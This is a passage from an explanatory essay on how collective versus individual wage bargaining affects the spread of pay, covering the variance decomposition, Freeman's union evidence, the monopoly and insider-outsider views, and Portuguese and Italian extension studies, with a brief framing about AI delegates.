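# How collective and individual wage bargaining affect the spread of pay, and what carries over to AI delegates bargaining over values

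## How pay is bargained and how its spread is measured

Collective bargaining is negotiation over pay and working conditions between an employer, or an association of employers, and a union that acts for many workers. Labour economists have long asked whether it leaves pay more equal than when each worker bargains alone. A similar question arises for AI delegates, which are AI systems that negotiate for a person or a group under their instructions. People could each send their own delegate, or share one among a group, to bargain over what they value as well as over money. The economists were writing about wages, so applying their findings to AI delegates is an inference.

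### Three ways of setting pay

In the simplest arrangement, a posted wage, the employer names a rate and the applicant takes it or looks elsewhere. Equitable Growth's *New research highlights the necessity of improving wage standards and bargaining power* suggests that low-paid work in the United States runs this way, and that workers have little chance to change the rate. In individual bargaining, one worker and the employer settle pay, so two equally productive people in the same post may be paid differently. In collective bargaining, a union and an employer agree on pay for many posts together. Unions usually want pay to depend on the job, not on the person who holds it, as Alex Bryson explains in his review for IZA World of Labor.

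Individual bargaining is common even in Germany, a country known for its unions. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, asked 772 German firms how they set pay and found that most were willing to bargain with individual workers. In slides on the same study, they list who gains under each arrangement. When firms post wages, the workers who gain are those who get jobs at high-wage firms. When workers bargain individually, the ones who gain have a better outside option (what a party gets if the talks fail, such as another job offer) or are better at using it. Collective bargaining creates a gap between union members and non-members, and the size of that gap depends on the country.

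Some workers outside a collective agreement bargain individually over pay, while others take a posted wage. Economists who estimate what unions do to pay usually compare workers under a collective agreement with both groups together. A finding that union pay is more equal than other pay therefore doesn't by itself show how collective bargaining compares with individual bargaining. The distinction matters for AI delegates because they exist to negotiate.

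Collective agreements vary in how many workers they cover. In the United States and Canada, the workers in one part of a firm vote on whether to have a union. If a majority wants one, it bargains for everyone in that unit, including those who never join. The United Automobile Workers, for example, represent production workers at Ford plants (Card, Lemieux and Riddell 2002, *Unions and the Wage Structure*). In much of continental Europe, bargaining takes place above the level of the firm. German unions typically negotiate with the employers of a whole industry in a region, and Italian unions negotiate nationally.

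Governments can then extend an agreement to people who had no part in it. Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer (2025) report in their survey of bargaining systems, *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure*, that about two-thirds of the rich countries in the OECD allow this. In France, Iceland, Italy and Spain, extension to all firms in an industry is automatic or nearly so, while in Germany a ministry has to decide on it. About 11 percent of French workers belonged to a union in 2016, but collective agreements covered practically all workers.

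This is why economists measure coverage, the share of workers whose pay a collective agreement at least partly determines, whether or not they belong to the union. Coverage was 12 percent in the United States in 2018 and averaged 62 percent over the countries that Jäger and colleagues compare. The premium is how much more a covered worker earns than a similar uncovered one. Studies that compare members with non-members can miss this premium entirely. In survey data from the 1990s that IZA World of Labor reproduces, the pay advantage of union members was statistically indistinguishable from zero in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, largely because non-members there were also paid union-bargained rates.

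Most industry agreements also leave room for further bargaining. They set a wage floor, or minimum, for each type of post, and under the favourability principle a firm-level deal or an individual contract may improve on the floor but not undercut it. Of 25 OECD countries with industry-level bargaining, 23 apply the principle in at least some contracts. The amount by which actual pay exceeds the floor is the wage cushion. If the floor for a machinist is 20 euros an hour and she earns 23, her cushion is 3 euros, or 15 percent. The collective agreement guarantees her the 20 euros, and a separate process, perhaps her own haggling, adds the other 3. The median cushions that Jäger and colleagues collect range from about 13 percent to nearly 80 percent.

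Suppose the union wins a 5 percent rise in the floor, to 21 euros. A German employer may leave the machinist at 23, which narrows the gap between her and a colleague on the floor. Some Austrian and Belgian agreements raise actual pay as well as the floor. Under one of those, the same percentage would take her to 24.15 and keep the gap the same in proportion. Two agreements with identical floors can therefore affect the spread of pay differently. German agreements also often contain opening clauses that let a firm in difficulty pay less than the floor. A US union contract instead fixes the firm's actual rates, with little scope for anyone it covers to earn more.

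### Measuring the spread

The spread of pay is how unequal it is, and economists nearly always measure it using the logarithm of wages. If three workers earn 10, 20 and 40 an hour, the natural logs of their wages are 2.30, 3.00 and 3.69, which are equally spaced because each worker earns twice as much as the one before. Differences in logs therefore correspond to proportional differences in pay. A gap of 0.10 is about 10 percent at any wage level, though this approximation is less accurate for bigger gaps (0.23 in logs is 26 percent). If everyone's pay doubles, every log rises by 0.69 and the gaps between them stay the same.

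The variance of log wages is their average squared distance from the mean. For the three workers, the distances are −0.69, 0 and 0.69, and the variance is 0.32. If an agreement raises the lowest wage to a floor of 14 and leaves the other two unchanged, the variance drops to 0.19.

That single number doesn't show where in the wage distribution the change took place, so economists use ratios of percentiles. The 90/50 ratio divides the wage at the 90th percentile (nine workers in ten earn less) by the median wage, and the 50/10 ratio divides the median by the wage at the 10th percentile. If those three wages are 50, 20 and 10, the 90/50 ratio is 2.5 and the 50/10 ratio is 2. A wage floor of 14 would cut the 50/10 ratio to 1.43 and leave the 90/50 ratio unchanged. In the samples of full-time, non-managerial, private-sector workers that Jäger and colleagues use, the American ratios for 2018 are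 2.49 and 1.95, compared with 1.84 and 1.73 in Germany. Most of the difference between the two countries is in the upper half of the wage distribution.

Pay above the 90th percentile could double without changing any of the ratios, but the variance would increase. Unlike the ratios, the variance can also be split exactly into a part within groups and a part between groups, and the standard formula for how bargaining affects the spread relies on that split.

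### The variance formula

The starting point is the wage a worker could expect without an agreement. Jäger and colleagues estimate it from the pay of uncovered workers, by gender, education and experience, and then assign each covered worker the figure for someone with the same characteristics. Write n for the log of this expected uncovered wage, measured from its average, so that n is zero for the average worker. Call its variance σ². A covered worker's expected log wage is then

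$$w_c = \beta + (1-\kappa)\,n .$$

The premium is the difference between the two, β − κn. β is the premium for a worker with an average expected wage, and κ is compression, the rate at which the premium falls as the expected wage rises. If κ is zero, an agreement gives everyone the same percentage raise. If κ is one, all covered workers earn the same, whatever they would have earned without the agreement. With κ at 0.21, two workers whose wages would differ by 10 percent without an agreement differ by about 8 percent when both are covered.

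Suppose now that a share C of workers is covered and that coverage has nothing to do with n: high and low earners are equally likely to have an agreement. Uncovered workers have mean zero and variance σ². Covered workers have mean β, and since an agreement shrinks every distance between them by the factor 1 − κ, their variance is (1 − κ)²σ². The average variance within the two groups is

$$(1-C)\,\sigma^2 + C(1-\kappa)^2\sigma^2 .$$

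To this one adds the variance between the groups. The overall mean is Cβ. Covered workers, a share C, sit (1 − C)β above it, and the rest, a share 1 − C, sit Cβ below it. Squaring and weighting gives

$$C(1-C)^2\beta^2 + (1-C)C^2\beta^2 = C(1-C)\beta^2 .$$

Add the two parts, subtract the σ² that would prevail with no coverage at all, and what remains is the effect of bargaining on the variance:

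$$\Delta = C(1-C)\,\beta^2 \;-\; C\left[1-(1-\kappa)^2\right]\sigma^2 .$$

The premium part, C(1 − C)β², widens the spread because some people earn more than others who are just like them. It is zero when nobody or everybody is covered, and largest when half the workforce is. The compression part narrows the spread in proportion to coverage. A union movement that wins a large raise for a small fraction of the workforce can therefore make pay less equal overall, even if it narrows differences among its own members.

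Card and colleagues write the same split more generally, as C times the difference in variance between covered and uncovered pay, plus C(1 − C) times the squared difference in mean pay. They credit the two-sector framework to Richard Freeman's 1980 work, and Jäger and colleagues take their version from Card (2001). Substituting (1 − κ)²σ² for the variance of covered pay gives the form derived here. The general form includes every pay difference among covered workers, even between two people of the same sex, schooling and experience, while the version with κ includes only differences that follow from those characteristics.

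### The United States and Germany in 2018

Jäger and colleagues publish all the inputs for 2018. For the United States, the premium is 0.232, compression is 0.210 and σ² is 0.13. For Germany, they are 0.158, 0.024 and 0.09. The results that follow are calculated from those inputs, and Jäger and colleagues do not report them.

The published premiums are for a worker at the 25th percentile of expected wages, but the formula uses the premium at the mean, so they have to be converted first. If expected wages are roughly normal, the 25th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations below the mean. In the United States the standard deviation is √0.13, or 0.36, which makes the distance 0.243. The premium therefore falls by 0.210 × 0.243 = 0.051, to 0.181. In Germany, where compression is almost zero, it falls only from 0.158 to 0.153. In the published simulations, going from no coverage to full coverage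 raises the mean predicted log wage by 0.18 in the United States and 0.15 in Germany, which supports the conversion.

Without the adjustment, unions in the United States would misleadingly appear to have no effect on the spread of pay, because with 0.232 in the formula, the premium part and the compression part at actual coverage both come to 0.0044.

| | Coverage | Premium part | Compression part | Change in variance |
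|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, actual | 9% | +0.0027 | −0.0044 | −0.0017 |
| United States, everyone covered | 100% | 0 | −0.0489 | −0.0489 |
| Germany, as recorded | 28% | +0.0047 | −0.0012 | +0.0035 |
| Germany, everyone covered | 100% | 0 | −0.0043 | −0.0043 |

(American coverage is 9 percent here and not 12 because the sample leaves out the public sector, managers and part-time workers.)

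At actual coverage, the American effect is to reduce a variance of 0.13 by about 0.002, or a little over 1 percent. If everyone were covered, the reduction would be 0.049, more than a third, which agrees with the fall from 0.13 to 0.08 in the published simulation. The German effect at recorded coverage is to widen the spread of pay. On these estimates, German agreements give nearly the same percentage raise to everyone they cover, which does little to narrow pay differences among covered workers and opens a gap between them and everyone else.

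Bargaining narrows the spread of pay at any level of coverage if [1 − (1 − κ)²]σ² is larger than β². This holds in the American data, where the values are 0.049 and 0.033. In the German data they are 0.004 and 0.023, so the spread widens as coverage rises to about 41 percent of workers, and bargaining has a net narrowing effect only above roughly 82 percent. The German coverage figure of 28 percent is too low because the public file suppresses some of the cells that record coverage. But at 50 percent the change in the spread would be +0.0037, practically the same as at 28 percent.

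The American figure at actual coverage was derived by assuming that coverage is unrelated to expected wages, which is not quite true in the American sample. Workers there whose expected log wage is 0.1 higher are about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be covered. This is mild selection, a difference between covered and uncovered workers that existed before any agreement. It widens the spread because the premium goes slightly more often to people who would have earned more anyway. Jäger and colleagues give a longer formula that adds a term for this selection. The term is about +0.0015 for the United States, which offsets nearly all of the 0.0017 reduction, and about +0.0005 for Germany, where the effect was already positive. This suggests that American unions at 9 percent coverage leave the spread of expected pay about where it was, and that the large effect applies only to a hypothetical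 economy where everyone has an agreement of the present American kind.

The calculation also leaves out well over half of the wage inequality in both countries. The σ² in the formula is the variance of wages predicted from gender, schooling and experience, which predict wages rather poorly. Actual log wages have a variance of 0.43 in the American sample and 0.21 in the German one. The part left out includes any gap between two similar people that exists because one bargained harder. The formula also takes the pay of uncovered workers as given. If agreements raise or lower wages at firms that have none, which economists call a spillover, σ² is no longer the spread that would exist without bargaining.

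## The view that collective bargaining narrows pay

Economists who studied unions and inequality before 1980 mostly looked at the union wage premium, which on its own makes pay less equal. Richard Freeman, an economist at Harvard, argued that a union also changes how the employer sets pay for everyone under the agreement. He estimated that this narrows pay by more than the premium widens it.

### The standard rate

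Unions narrow pay mainly through the standard rate, a rule that ties pay to the job. In a non-union plant, a foreman might pay five press operators 10, 11, 12, 16 and 21 dollars an hour. The differences may partly reflect skill and partly whom the foreman likes. Under a standard rate, the agreement sets one wage for experienced press operators, and all five get it. Learners can start lower, but they reach the full rate after a fixed period.

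Some agreements set a range of pay for a job instead of a single wage, and workers move up the range through either merit review or automatic progression. Under merit review, a supervisor decides each worker's raise based on performance. Under automatic progression, raises depend on time served, so two operators who started on the same day earn the same. Unions prefer automatic progression, which in practice often becomes a single rate. Freeman (1981), in *Union Wage Practices and Wage Dispersion Within Establishments*, cites a 1960 study by Slichter, Healy and Livernash, who found that 87 percent of workers on such plans had already reached the top of their range.

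Merit review is much rarer under union contracts. In the 1970s, 43 percent of major American companies used it for blue-collar workers, but only 12.5 percent of major union contracts provided for it. Even under those contracts, a worker who didn't get a merit raise could file a grievance and win, which pushed the plan back towards automatic raises. Unions also broadened job classes, so that people doing somewhat different work earned the same rate, and they pressed plants in the same industry to pay alike.

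The rule clearly narrows the spread of pay only when workers are paid for their time. If a union wins the same piece rate for everyone, a worker who makes twice as many parts still earns twice as much. For this reason, Freeman chose industries that usually pay by the hour.

### Why a union would choose it

The simplest explanation is that most members gain. The five operators earn 14 dollars on average, but the median operator earns only 12, because the highest-paid operator earns 21 and raises the average. If the union proposes moving everyone to 14, the employer's wage bill stays the same, and the proposal wins a vote because three operators get a raise and two take a cut.

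Milder proposals win too. Suppose the union moves each wage w a fraction t of the way towards the average m:

$$w' = (1-t)\,w + t\,m .$$

A member who earns w gains t(m − w), which is positive if w is below the average, m. So if the median member earns less than the average, a majority gains from any amount of compression. This is the median-voter model of a union, in which the leaders do what the median member wants.

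Evidence on who supports unions fits this account. Freeman cites a study by Henry Farber and Daniel Saks of American votes on whether to unionize, which found that workers who earned less than their firm's average were significantly more likely to vote for a union. In a 1977 survey of non-union blue-collar workers, the 126 who said they would vote for a union earned about 15 percent less than the 182 who said they would vote against one.

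The model doesn't explain why the 21-dollar operator would belong to the union. Agell and Lommerud (1992) consider this a weakness of the usual theories of redistributive unions and propose insurance as another explanation. Suppose recruits don't yet know how productive they will be, and each has an even chance of being worth 10 or 30 dollars an hour. If the employer pays each recruit what she is worth, they will earn 20 on average. But a recruit who would dislike a halving of her pay as much as she would enjoy a doubling would accept a guaranteed wage as low as 17.32. A standard rate of 18 is therefore a good deal for every such recruit when she joins, including those who later prove to be worth 30.

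Workers can't buy private insurance against turning out to be mediocre at their jobs, so Agell (2002) treats pay compression as a second-best way of sharing that risk. Freeman makes a related argument about supervisors, borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a choice behind a "veil of ignorance". Workers who can't tell whether the next foreman will favour them, and who care most about the worst case, will want a narrow range of pay. Both arguments are strongest before workers know where they stand, because once the 30-dollar worker knows she is worth 30 dollars, she has a reason to leave.

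The insurance explanation can be tested because members who want insurance may accept lower average pay in return for less risk, whereas in the standard bargaining models a stronger union wins higher pay. Fitzenberger, Kohn and Lembcke (2006), in *Union Wage Effects in Germany*, tested this with a German earnings survey from 2001. They separated bargaining coverage from union strength, which they measured by the share of employees in each segment of the labour market who are union members. Where that share was higher, pay was more equal and also lower, especially towards the top of the pay range.

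This evidence only weakly supports the insurance explanation. The earnings survey didn't record who was a union member, so Fitzenberger and colleagues estimated membership using another survey. A union that valued equality for its own sake, or that held pay down to protect jobs, could produce the same pattern.

Collective bargaining may also narrow pay because a union has to enforce the terms it wins. *The Minimum Rate Policy*, an older text on union practice, considers a union that bargains a separate hourly rate for each worker. If the union could enforce these rates, it would control actual wages completely, but each rate would concern only one person. Unions had not favored this approach, and a standard rate was simpler.

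Anyone who knows the standard rate for a job can check a pay slip against it. With personal rates, the union would have to argue about how good each worker is, and Freeman thinks a worker's true contribution is extremely difficult to measure. He also expects workers on similar pay to show more solidarity, which makes the union stronger.

Personal terms also cause trouble inside the union. *The Analysis of Union Behavior*, a survey of economic models of unions, concludes that if an employer gave a union a lump sum to divide among its members, the union would struggle to find a stable way of giving them different amounts.

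All of these explanations could be true at once, and economists can't easily separate them by looking at union contracts. To infer what a union wants from what it got, an economist has to assume something about how the bargaining went. *The Analysis of Union Behavior* reviews studies of union aims that assume the union can impose any settlement it likes. Studies that assume this would attribute a narrow pay scale to the union's wishes alone, even if the employer also found it convenient.

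### Freeman's evidence

In *Unionism and the Dispersion of Wages* (1980), Freeman compared union and non-union pay among men in the American private sector. He found that pay varied less among union workers, and that unions narrowed the gap between blue-collar workers and their better-paid white-collar colleagues. These effects outweighed the inequality created by the union pay premium, so unions made pay more equal overall.

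But most of the available data covered individuals and couldn't show what happened inside a plant. Freeman's 1981 study used a government survey of nine manufacturing industries, with wages for individual workers in nearly 3,000 plants, about half of them unionised. He reports 500,000 workers, though his industry figures add up to about 413,000. The survey also recorded how each plant set pay. It counted workers as having "individual determination" if there was no formal pay structure and their pay depended mainly on their own qualifications.

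The standard deviation of log wages within plants was on average 22 percent lower where there was a union. Adjusting for plant size, region and the mix of occupations made little difference. Pay also varied less with a union in 124 of 176 narrowly defined occupations, and the difference was statistically significant at the 95 percent level in 51 of them. In the other 52 occupations pay varied more, significantly so in only 8.

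The table illustrates the link between pay rules and the spread of pay in four of the nine industries. Each cell gives the union figure first.

| Industry | Workers on a single rate | Workers with individually determined pay | Standard deviation of log wages within plants | Difference in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paints and varnishes | 52% / 13% | 4% / 44% | 0.089 / 0.128 | −30% |
| Industrial chemicals | 75% / 27% | 2% / 9% | 0.073 / 0.109 | −33% |
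| Non-ferrous foundries | 40% / 13% | 5% / 36% | 0.127 / 0.169 | −25% |
| Cotton and man-made fibres | 65% / 62% | 0% / 5% | 0.137 / 0.139 | −1% |

In the cotton industry, union and non-union plants had almost the same pay rules and almost the same spread of pay. But after Freeman adjusted for the plants' other characteristics, the spread was about 8 percent lower in union plants.

To find out how much of the narrowing came from the pay rules, he added the share of workers on each type of pay plan to his regressions. If unions narrow pay by changing the rules, the union effect should shrink once the rules are held constant. It shrank in all nine industries but cotton, by more than half in four and by over 40 percent in another two. The remaining effect suggests that unions also affect how a given plan works, as when grievances make merit raises nearly automatic.

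These regressions are more direct evidence on individual bargaining than the usual comparisons, which mix it with posted wages. In textile dyeing, a plant that set everyone's pay individually would have a variance of log wages about 0.015 higher than one that paid everyone single rates. That is a large difference, since the average variance in a non-union dyeing plant was 0.019. But the survey didn't record whether workers with individual rates had haggled over them or the employer had decided them alone.

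The narrowing was more modest between plants. After adjusting for region and occupation, Freeman found that average pay varied less across union plants than across non-union plants in six of the nine industries, though in one of the six, cotton, the difference was practically zero. The difference was large in paints, where the variance between plants was 0.005 with a union and 0.015 without. In household furniture, pay varied more across union plants, with a variance of 0.0046 compared with 0.0029 across non-union plants. Freeman's explanation is that unions want equal rates across plants but also want as much as each employer can be made to pay, and these aims conflict because some employers can be made to pay more than others.

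The premium did little to offset the narrowing. It averaged about 6 percent in these industries, and in six of the nine it added less than 0.001 to the variance. Combining all these effects, Freeman finds that unions reduced the spread of blue-collar pay in six industries. When he adds white-collar workers, the spread falls in all nine, because union raises bring blue-collar pay closer to white-collar pay.

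The result for all nine industries is much less certain than the result within plants. The wage survey had no data on white-collar pay, so he took the gap between blue-collar and white-collar pay from another source, which covered only three non-union firms in paints and two each in chemicals and wool. He also had to assume that unions have no effect on white-collar pay. In wool, his figures show that unions widened the spread of blue-collar pay, and the total effect is a reduction only because of the white-collar gap he estimated from two firms.

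A comparison of plants at one point in time can't rule out selection. Unions may form where pay is already equal, perhaps because workers with similar pay find it easier to organise. Freeman replies that the evidence, if anything, suggests the opposite. Some non-union firms told the researcher Fred Foulkes that they avoided merit pay because they feared it would bring in a union. If so, the threat of a union was already narrowing pay in some of the non-union plants, and the comparison would understate how much unions narrow pay. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on interviews and voting patterns. Later studies test for selection more directly by following workers and firms over time.

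### When senior or skilled members decide

The voting argument can also predict the opposite of compression. Suppose the five operators earn 8, 13, 15, 16 and 18 dollars. The average is still 14, but the median is now 15, and a single rate of 14 would cut the pay of three of the five members. A union that follows its median member would reject it. If long-serving or skilled workers hold most of the votes, or most of the offices, the union may protect the pay differences that benefit them.

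American unions have rules of this kind, especially for seniority. *Seniority Rules and the Gains from Union Organization (1986)* models a union whose first members want to gain as much as possible from having organised it. In the model, pay that rises with seniority works as a hidden initiation fee, because later recruits accept lower starting pay while the founders collect the higher rates.

Researchers were unsure for some time whether seniority raises pay more in union jobs, because in simple comparisons pay rises more steeply with seniority among non-union workers. Farber (1987), in *Returns to Seniority in Union and Nonunion Jobs*, argues that these comparisons overstate the return to seniority, more so for non-union workers. For example, people tend to stay in jobs that pay well, so long-serving workers can earn more even if seniority itself does not raise pay. In the corrected estimates,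 seniority raises pay more in union jobs.

The closest test of the voting argument is *Bargaining Unit Composition and the Returns to Education and Tenure* (Babcock and Engberg, 1999), which studied teachers' contracts in Pennsylvania from 1983 to 1989. The pay gap between long-serving and newer teachers was larger in districts where the median teacher had served longer. This pattern was very strong where the local community backed union activity, and weak or absent where it did not. Districts with older staff may differ in other ways, but that wouldn't easily explain why the pattern depends on support for the union. The evidence therefore fits the median-voter model, which predicts a wider pay gap in this case.

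Teachers' unions may also reward officials who widen that gap. Hartney (2023), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of union influence, reports that the only consistent predictor of whether a union would endorse a sitting school board member was whether the district had raised senior teachers' pay before the election.

Pay can still vary under a standard rate. A typical American teachers' contract sets salary by education and years of experience, so a principal can't pay a favourite more than a colleague with the same record. The rule removes differences between people in the same position, but the gaps between positions are decided separately and affect more of the spread. On Freeman's figures, averaged over his nine industries, about 60 percent of the variance in production workers' pay was between plants, 25 percent was between occupations in the same plant, and 15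 percent was between people in the same occupation and plant. A single rate for each job would remove only that last part.

The voting argument predicts compression only if the median wage among those who vote is below their average wage. The voters may also be a narrow group. Members of a union of well-paid electricians can earn very similar wages and still want a wide gap between electricians and labourers. The argument also requires union leaders to follow the majority. Kaufman, in *Models of Union Wage Determination*, traces a disagreement over this requirement to the 1940s, when John Dunlop modelled unions in economic terms and Arthur Ross in political ones.

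The best-paid members must also stay. If the 21-dollar operator from the first example quits, the other four earn 12.25 on average, and a single rate at that level gives the median worker less than the 14 she voted for. Finally, members must vote on a single question, how much to narrow pay. If they can also choose whether to narrow it by skill, by seniority or by plant, there may be no proposal that beats all the others, and the result can depend on who decides what goes to a vote.

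Broad membership makes the first of these conditions more likely to hold, and it may also change what members want. In *Heterogeneity of the Trade Union Membership Effect on Support for Redistribution*, Mosimann and Pontusson (2020) used surveys from Britain, Germany and Sweden and found that members of unions that span a wide range of incomes tend to be more supportive of redistribution, whatever they earn. Self-interest alone would not explain this support among high earners. However, the surveys asked about government redistribution. High earners who already support redistribution may also be more willing to join a broad union.

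Even broad union movements have some choice about how far to narrow pay. Thelen and Ibsen write in *Diverging Solidarity* that Swedish unions still pursue equal outcomes in wage bargaining, while Danish unions have turned towards giving workers an equal chance of a good job rather than equal wages across occupations.

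## The view that unions protect members at outsiders' expense

Freeman compared union workers with non-union workers and took non-union pay as given. But the economist Milton Friedman had argued in 1962 that unions push non-union pay down. Freeman and Medoff (1984), in *What Do Unions Do?*, call this the monopoly view, in which a union is a seller that has cornered part of the market for labour. They write that this view led most economists to judge unions a negative force in society.

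### Higher pay and fewer jobs

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) argues that when a union raises the wage in an occupation, employers hire fewer people there, as buyers do with anything whose price rises. The people who would have had those jobs look for work elsewhere, and their competition lowers pay in other occupations. He adds that unions have generally been strongest among workers who would have earned good wages anyway, so on his account they raise the pay of better-paid workers at the expense of worse-paid ones.

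Suppose 100 equally skilled people work in mines and on farms, 50 in each, and all earn 20 dollars an hour. A union then raises the miners' wage to 25 dollars, while total spending on wages stays at 1,000 dollars an hour in each industry. The mines can now employ only 40 people. The other ten move to the farms, where 60 people share 1,000 dollars and earn 16.67 each. Everyone still has a job and total pay is the same, but 40 people earn 50 percent more than the other 60.

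The size of the loss depends on how employers respond. If the mine owners had kept all 50 miners at 25 dollars, farm pay would have stayed at 20, and the owners or their customers would have paid for the raise.

Friedman roughly estimated that unions had raised the wages of 10 to 15 percent of American workers by 10 to 15 percent, and lowered everyone else's by about 4 percent. If all workers had started on the same pay and total pay had stayed the same, everyone else would have lost between 1 and 3 percent. His 4 percent figure therefore depends on a further assumption, such as that union members were better paid to begin with, which he believed.

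He also thought that people overestimate unions' effect on wages, because where there is a union, every raise comes through it, including raises that would have happened anyway. The wages of domestic servants had risen greatly without a union. But in his view a strong union could do harm, and employers could share in the gains. In the 1930s, after the courts struck down a law supporting a price-fixing cartel of coal operators, the miners' union called stoppages whenever stocks of coal grew large enough to push the price down. Mine owners and miners shared the proceeds, and the mines employed fewer people.

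In *Free To Choose*, Milton and Rose Friedman argued that organising every worker would not stop unions from protecting members at outsiders' expense. It could raise wages for people who get jobs and increase unemployment for the rest, though they thought a mixture of strong and weak unions was more likely.

### What Lewis measured

H. Gregg Lewis, also at Chicago, estimated how much unions had changed the pay gaps between American industries. *The Effects of Unions on Industrial Wage Differentials* (Lewis, 1962) draws on seventeen earlier studies of groups such as coal miners, barbers, hotel staff and airline pilots. Lewis concluded that an industry whose workforce was 10 percentage points more unionised paid about 1 to 2 percent more as a result, except when prices were rising or falling fast.

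He then estimated what each industry would have paid without unions. In 1929, the standard deviation of relative pay across industries was 29.6 percent, and it would have been 29.5 percent without unions. In 1953, it was 28.7 percent, and it would have been 26.4 percent without them. Unions were stronger in the better-paying industries, so they widened the gaps, as Friedman argued, but the effect was small. The estimates cover only the average pay of each industry, so they leave out the narrowing within plants that Freeman later found.

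Lewis warned that his estimates could not show whether unions had raised or lowered anyone's pay in absolute terms. In the mining example, the gap would also be 50 percent if the miners' pay had risen from 20 dollars to 30 and the farm workers' pay had stayed at 20, so nobody can tell from the gap alone whether the outsiders lost anything.

Even the gap is hard to measure. Lewis gives the example of a pilots' union that wins 25 percent more than pilots would otherwise earn. Airlines then ask for better health and more flying experience from new pilots, so part of the 25 percent pays for better pilots. The stricter requirements also exclude some people who could once have become pilots. John Dunlop, who commented on the paper, doubted that the gap could be measured at all. He argued that a union changes hiring, training, technology and management, so you can't add one to a firm and hold everything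 else constant.

### Insiders, outsiders and new hires

In Friedman's account, people who miss out on union jobs mostly find worse ones. Insider-outsider theory, which the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed in the 1980s, explains why they may find no job at all. Suppose an outsider, an unemployed machinist, would work for 30,000 dollars a year, but hiring and training her would cost 6,000. If she would stay three years, that cost comes to 2,000 a year. The insider, the machinist who already has the job, can then ask for nearly 32,000 before replacing him would save the employer money, so her willingness to work for less doesn't bring the wage down.

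A union strengthens insiders because it can threaten a strike by all of them at once. It may also ignore outsiders, because people without jobs usually can't vote in it. For example, a plant with 100 union members might lose orders in a recession and lay off 20 members, who then leave the union. When orders return, the remaining 80 can either ask for a raise or hold their pay steady so that the employer rehires. All 80 gain from the raise, so they may choose it, and unemployment can then persist after the recession ends.

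Insiders can also lose their jobs, which should restrain their wage claims. Bryson's review for IZA World of Labor finds no strong evidence that union bargaining closes workplaces, and suggests that unions moderate their claims because their members understand the risk. But unionised workplaces in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia seem to grow more slowly than others. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since slower growth mainly hurts people who haven't been hired yet. The review also reports that low-skilled workers get the largest union wage premium and suffer the largest job losses.

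Future recruits have no vote either. Under a two-tier contract, the union and the employer agree on a lower pay scale for new hires and keep the old one for current staff. An employer who needs to cut costs might offer to keep current machinists at 30 dollars an hour and pay everyone who joins later 20, so that no voter loses pay. Pay still follows a rule, but the rule now includes the date of hiring, so two people can earn different amounts for the same job.

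The arrangement may not last, because the new hires eventually vote. If ten of the original 100 workers leave each year and recruits replace them, the lower tier makes up half the workforce after five years and could then demand equal pay. Jäger and colleagues point out that it is an open question whether a better scale for new hires would also raise senior workers' pay. This is difficult to study because unions and employers usually negotiate both scales together.

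Job losses also distort the usual measures of the spread. In the earlier example of three workers on 10, 20 and 40 dollars an hour, the variance of log wages was 0.32. If the worker on 10 dollars loses her job, the variance falls to 0.12 for the remaining two. Pay appears much more equal, although she now earns nothing. It therefore helps to look at employment as well as wages.

### Portugal's halt to extensions

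In 2009, about 11 percent of Portuguese workers belonged to a union and about 25 percent of firms belonged to an employers' association. But industry agreements covered most of the workforce, because the government extended almost all of them to non-members. On 21 June 2011, in the middle of a financial crisis, a new government took office and immediately stopped extending them.

An extension normally took several months to process, so the government had extended most of the agreements signed before March 2011, while those signed between 1 March and 20 June got no extension within a year. The negotiators could hardly have planned for this, because in February nobody knew that Portugal would ask for a bailout in April or hold an election in June. Hijzen and Martins (2020), in *No Extension without Representation*, compared industries that had signed just before the cut-off with those that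 had signed just after, a method called regression discontinuity. Their data included 36 agreements, which applied to about a fifth of private-sector workers, and the main comparison used 31.

They conclude that extensions reduced employment growth over the year to October 2011 by 5 to 10 percentage points. They also find signs that the effect came through wages in the lower part of the pay distribution. Extensions seem to have compressed pay at the bottom and led some people to lose their jobs.

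Firms outside the employers' associations appear to have suffered most. In one of Hijzen and Martins's preferred estimates, extensions slowed employment growth by 12 points at those firms and by 5 points at member firms. Large, productive firms can negotiate a wage they can afford, and an extension then forces it on smaller competitors that can't. The insiders here include employers, as in Friedman's example of the coal owners.

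There are several reasons to treat the numbers with caution. Some estimates are as large as 16 points, but they measure the change from the previous year's growth. The industries with extensions had been growing about 9 points faster than the others, so part of their slowdown may have been a return to normal. Without the adjustment for earlier growth, one version of the analysis shows member firms losing more than outside firms. The industries with extensions also had smaller firms and exported less. Hijzen and Martins control for both, but they have few agreements to work with.

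The circumstances were also unusual, because Portugal was in a recession and extensions applied retroactively. A firm that had never signed an agreement typically owed about six months of back pay. In one set of estimates, the effect on those firms would have been about 40 percent smaller without the back pay. Martins also had a stake in the result, since he was Portugal's Secretary of State for Employment from 2011 to 2013 and helped design the policy, as the paper discloses.

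Portuguese data for 2008 to 2011 show a smaller effect. Martins (2019), in *30,000 minimum wages*, found that after an extension, pay rose for workers who kept their jobs, but formal employment fell by about 2 percent over four months. Total wage bills also fell, so the lost jobs must have outweighed the raises.

Results from other countries vary. Hijzen and Martins cite a South African study which found that extensions reduced employment by around 10 percent compared with the same industry in neighbouring districts, and a Dutch study that found little effect. The Netherlands extends an agreement only if those who signed it represent enough of the industry, which may be why extensions do less harm there. In Portugal, though, the share of the industry that the employers' association represented made no significant difference.

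### National pay scales in Italy and Germany

National agreements can also shut people in less productive regions out of jobs. Italy's 346 national agreements cover almost 98 percent of employees and set the same wage floors in Milan as in Calabria, where firms are much less productive. Italian firms can rarely pay less than these floors. German firms have more freedom to pay below agreed wages, and many in the former East Germany have done so.

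Boeri, Ichino and colleagues (2021) compared 103 Italian provinces with 96 German regions in *Wage Equalization and Regional Misallocation*. The productivity gap between Italy's richer north and poorer south is almost the same as the gap between Germany's richer west and poorer east, but the pay gaps differ.

| | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gap between the richer and poorer part | 19.0% | 19.9% |
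| Pay gap between the richer and poorer part | 4.3% | 29.7% |
| Extra pay in a province with 1% higher productivity | 0.20% | 0.74% |
| Fall in the non-employment rate in a province with 1% higher productivity | 1.43% | 0.25% |

(The last row gives proportional changes, so a fall of 1.43 percent takes a non-employment rate of 40 percent to about 39.4.)

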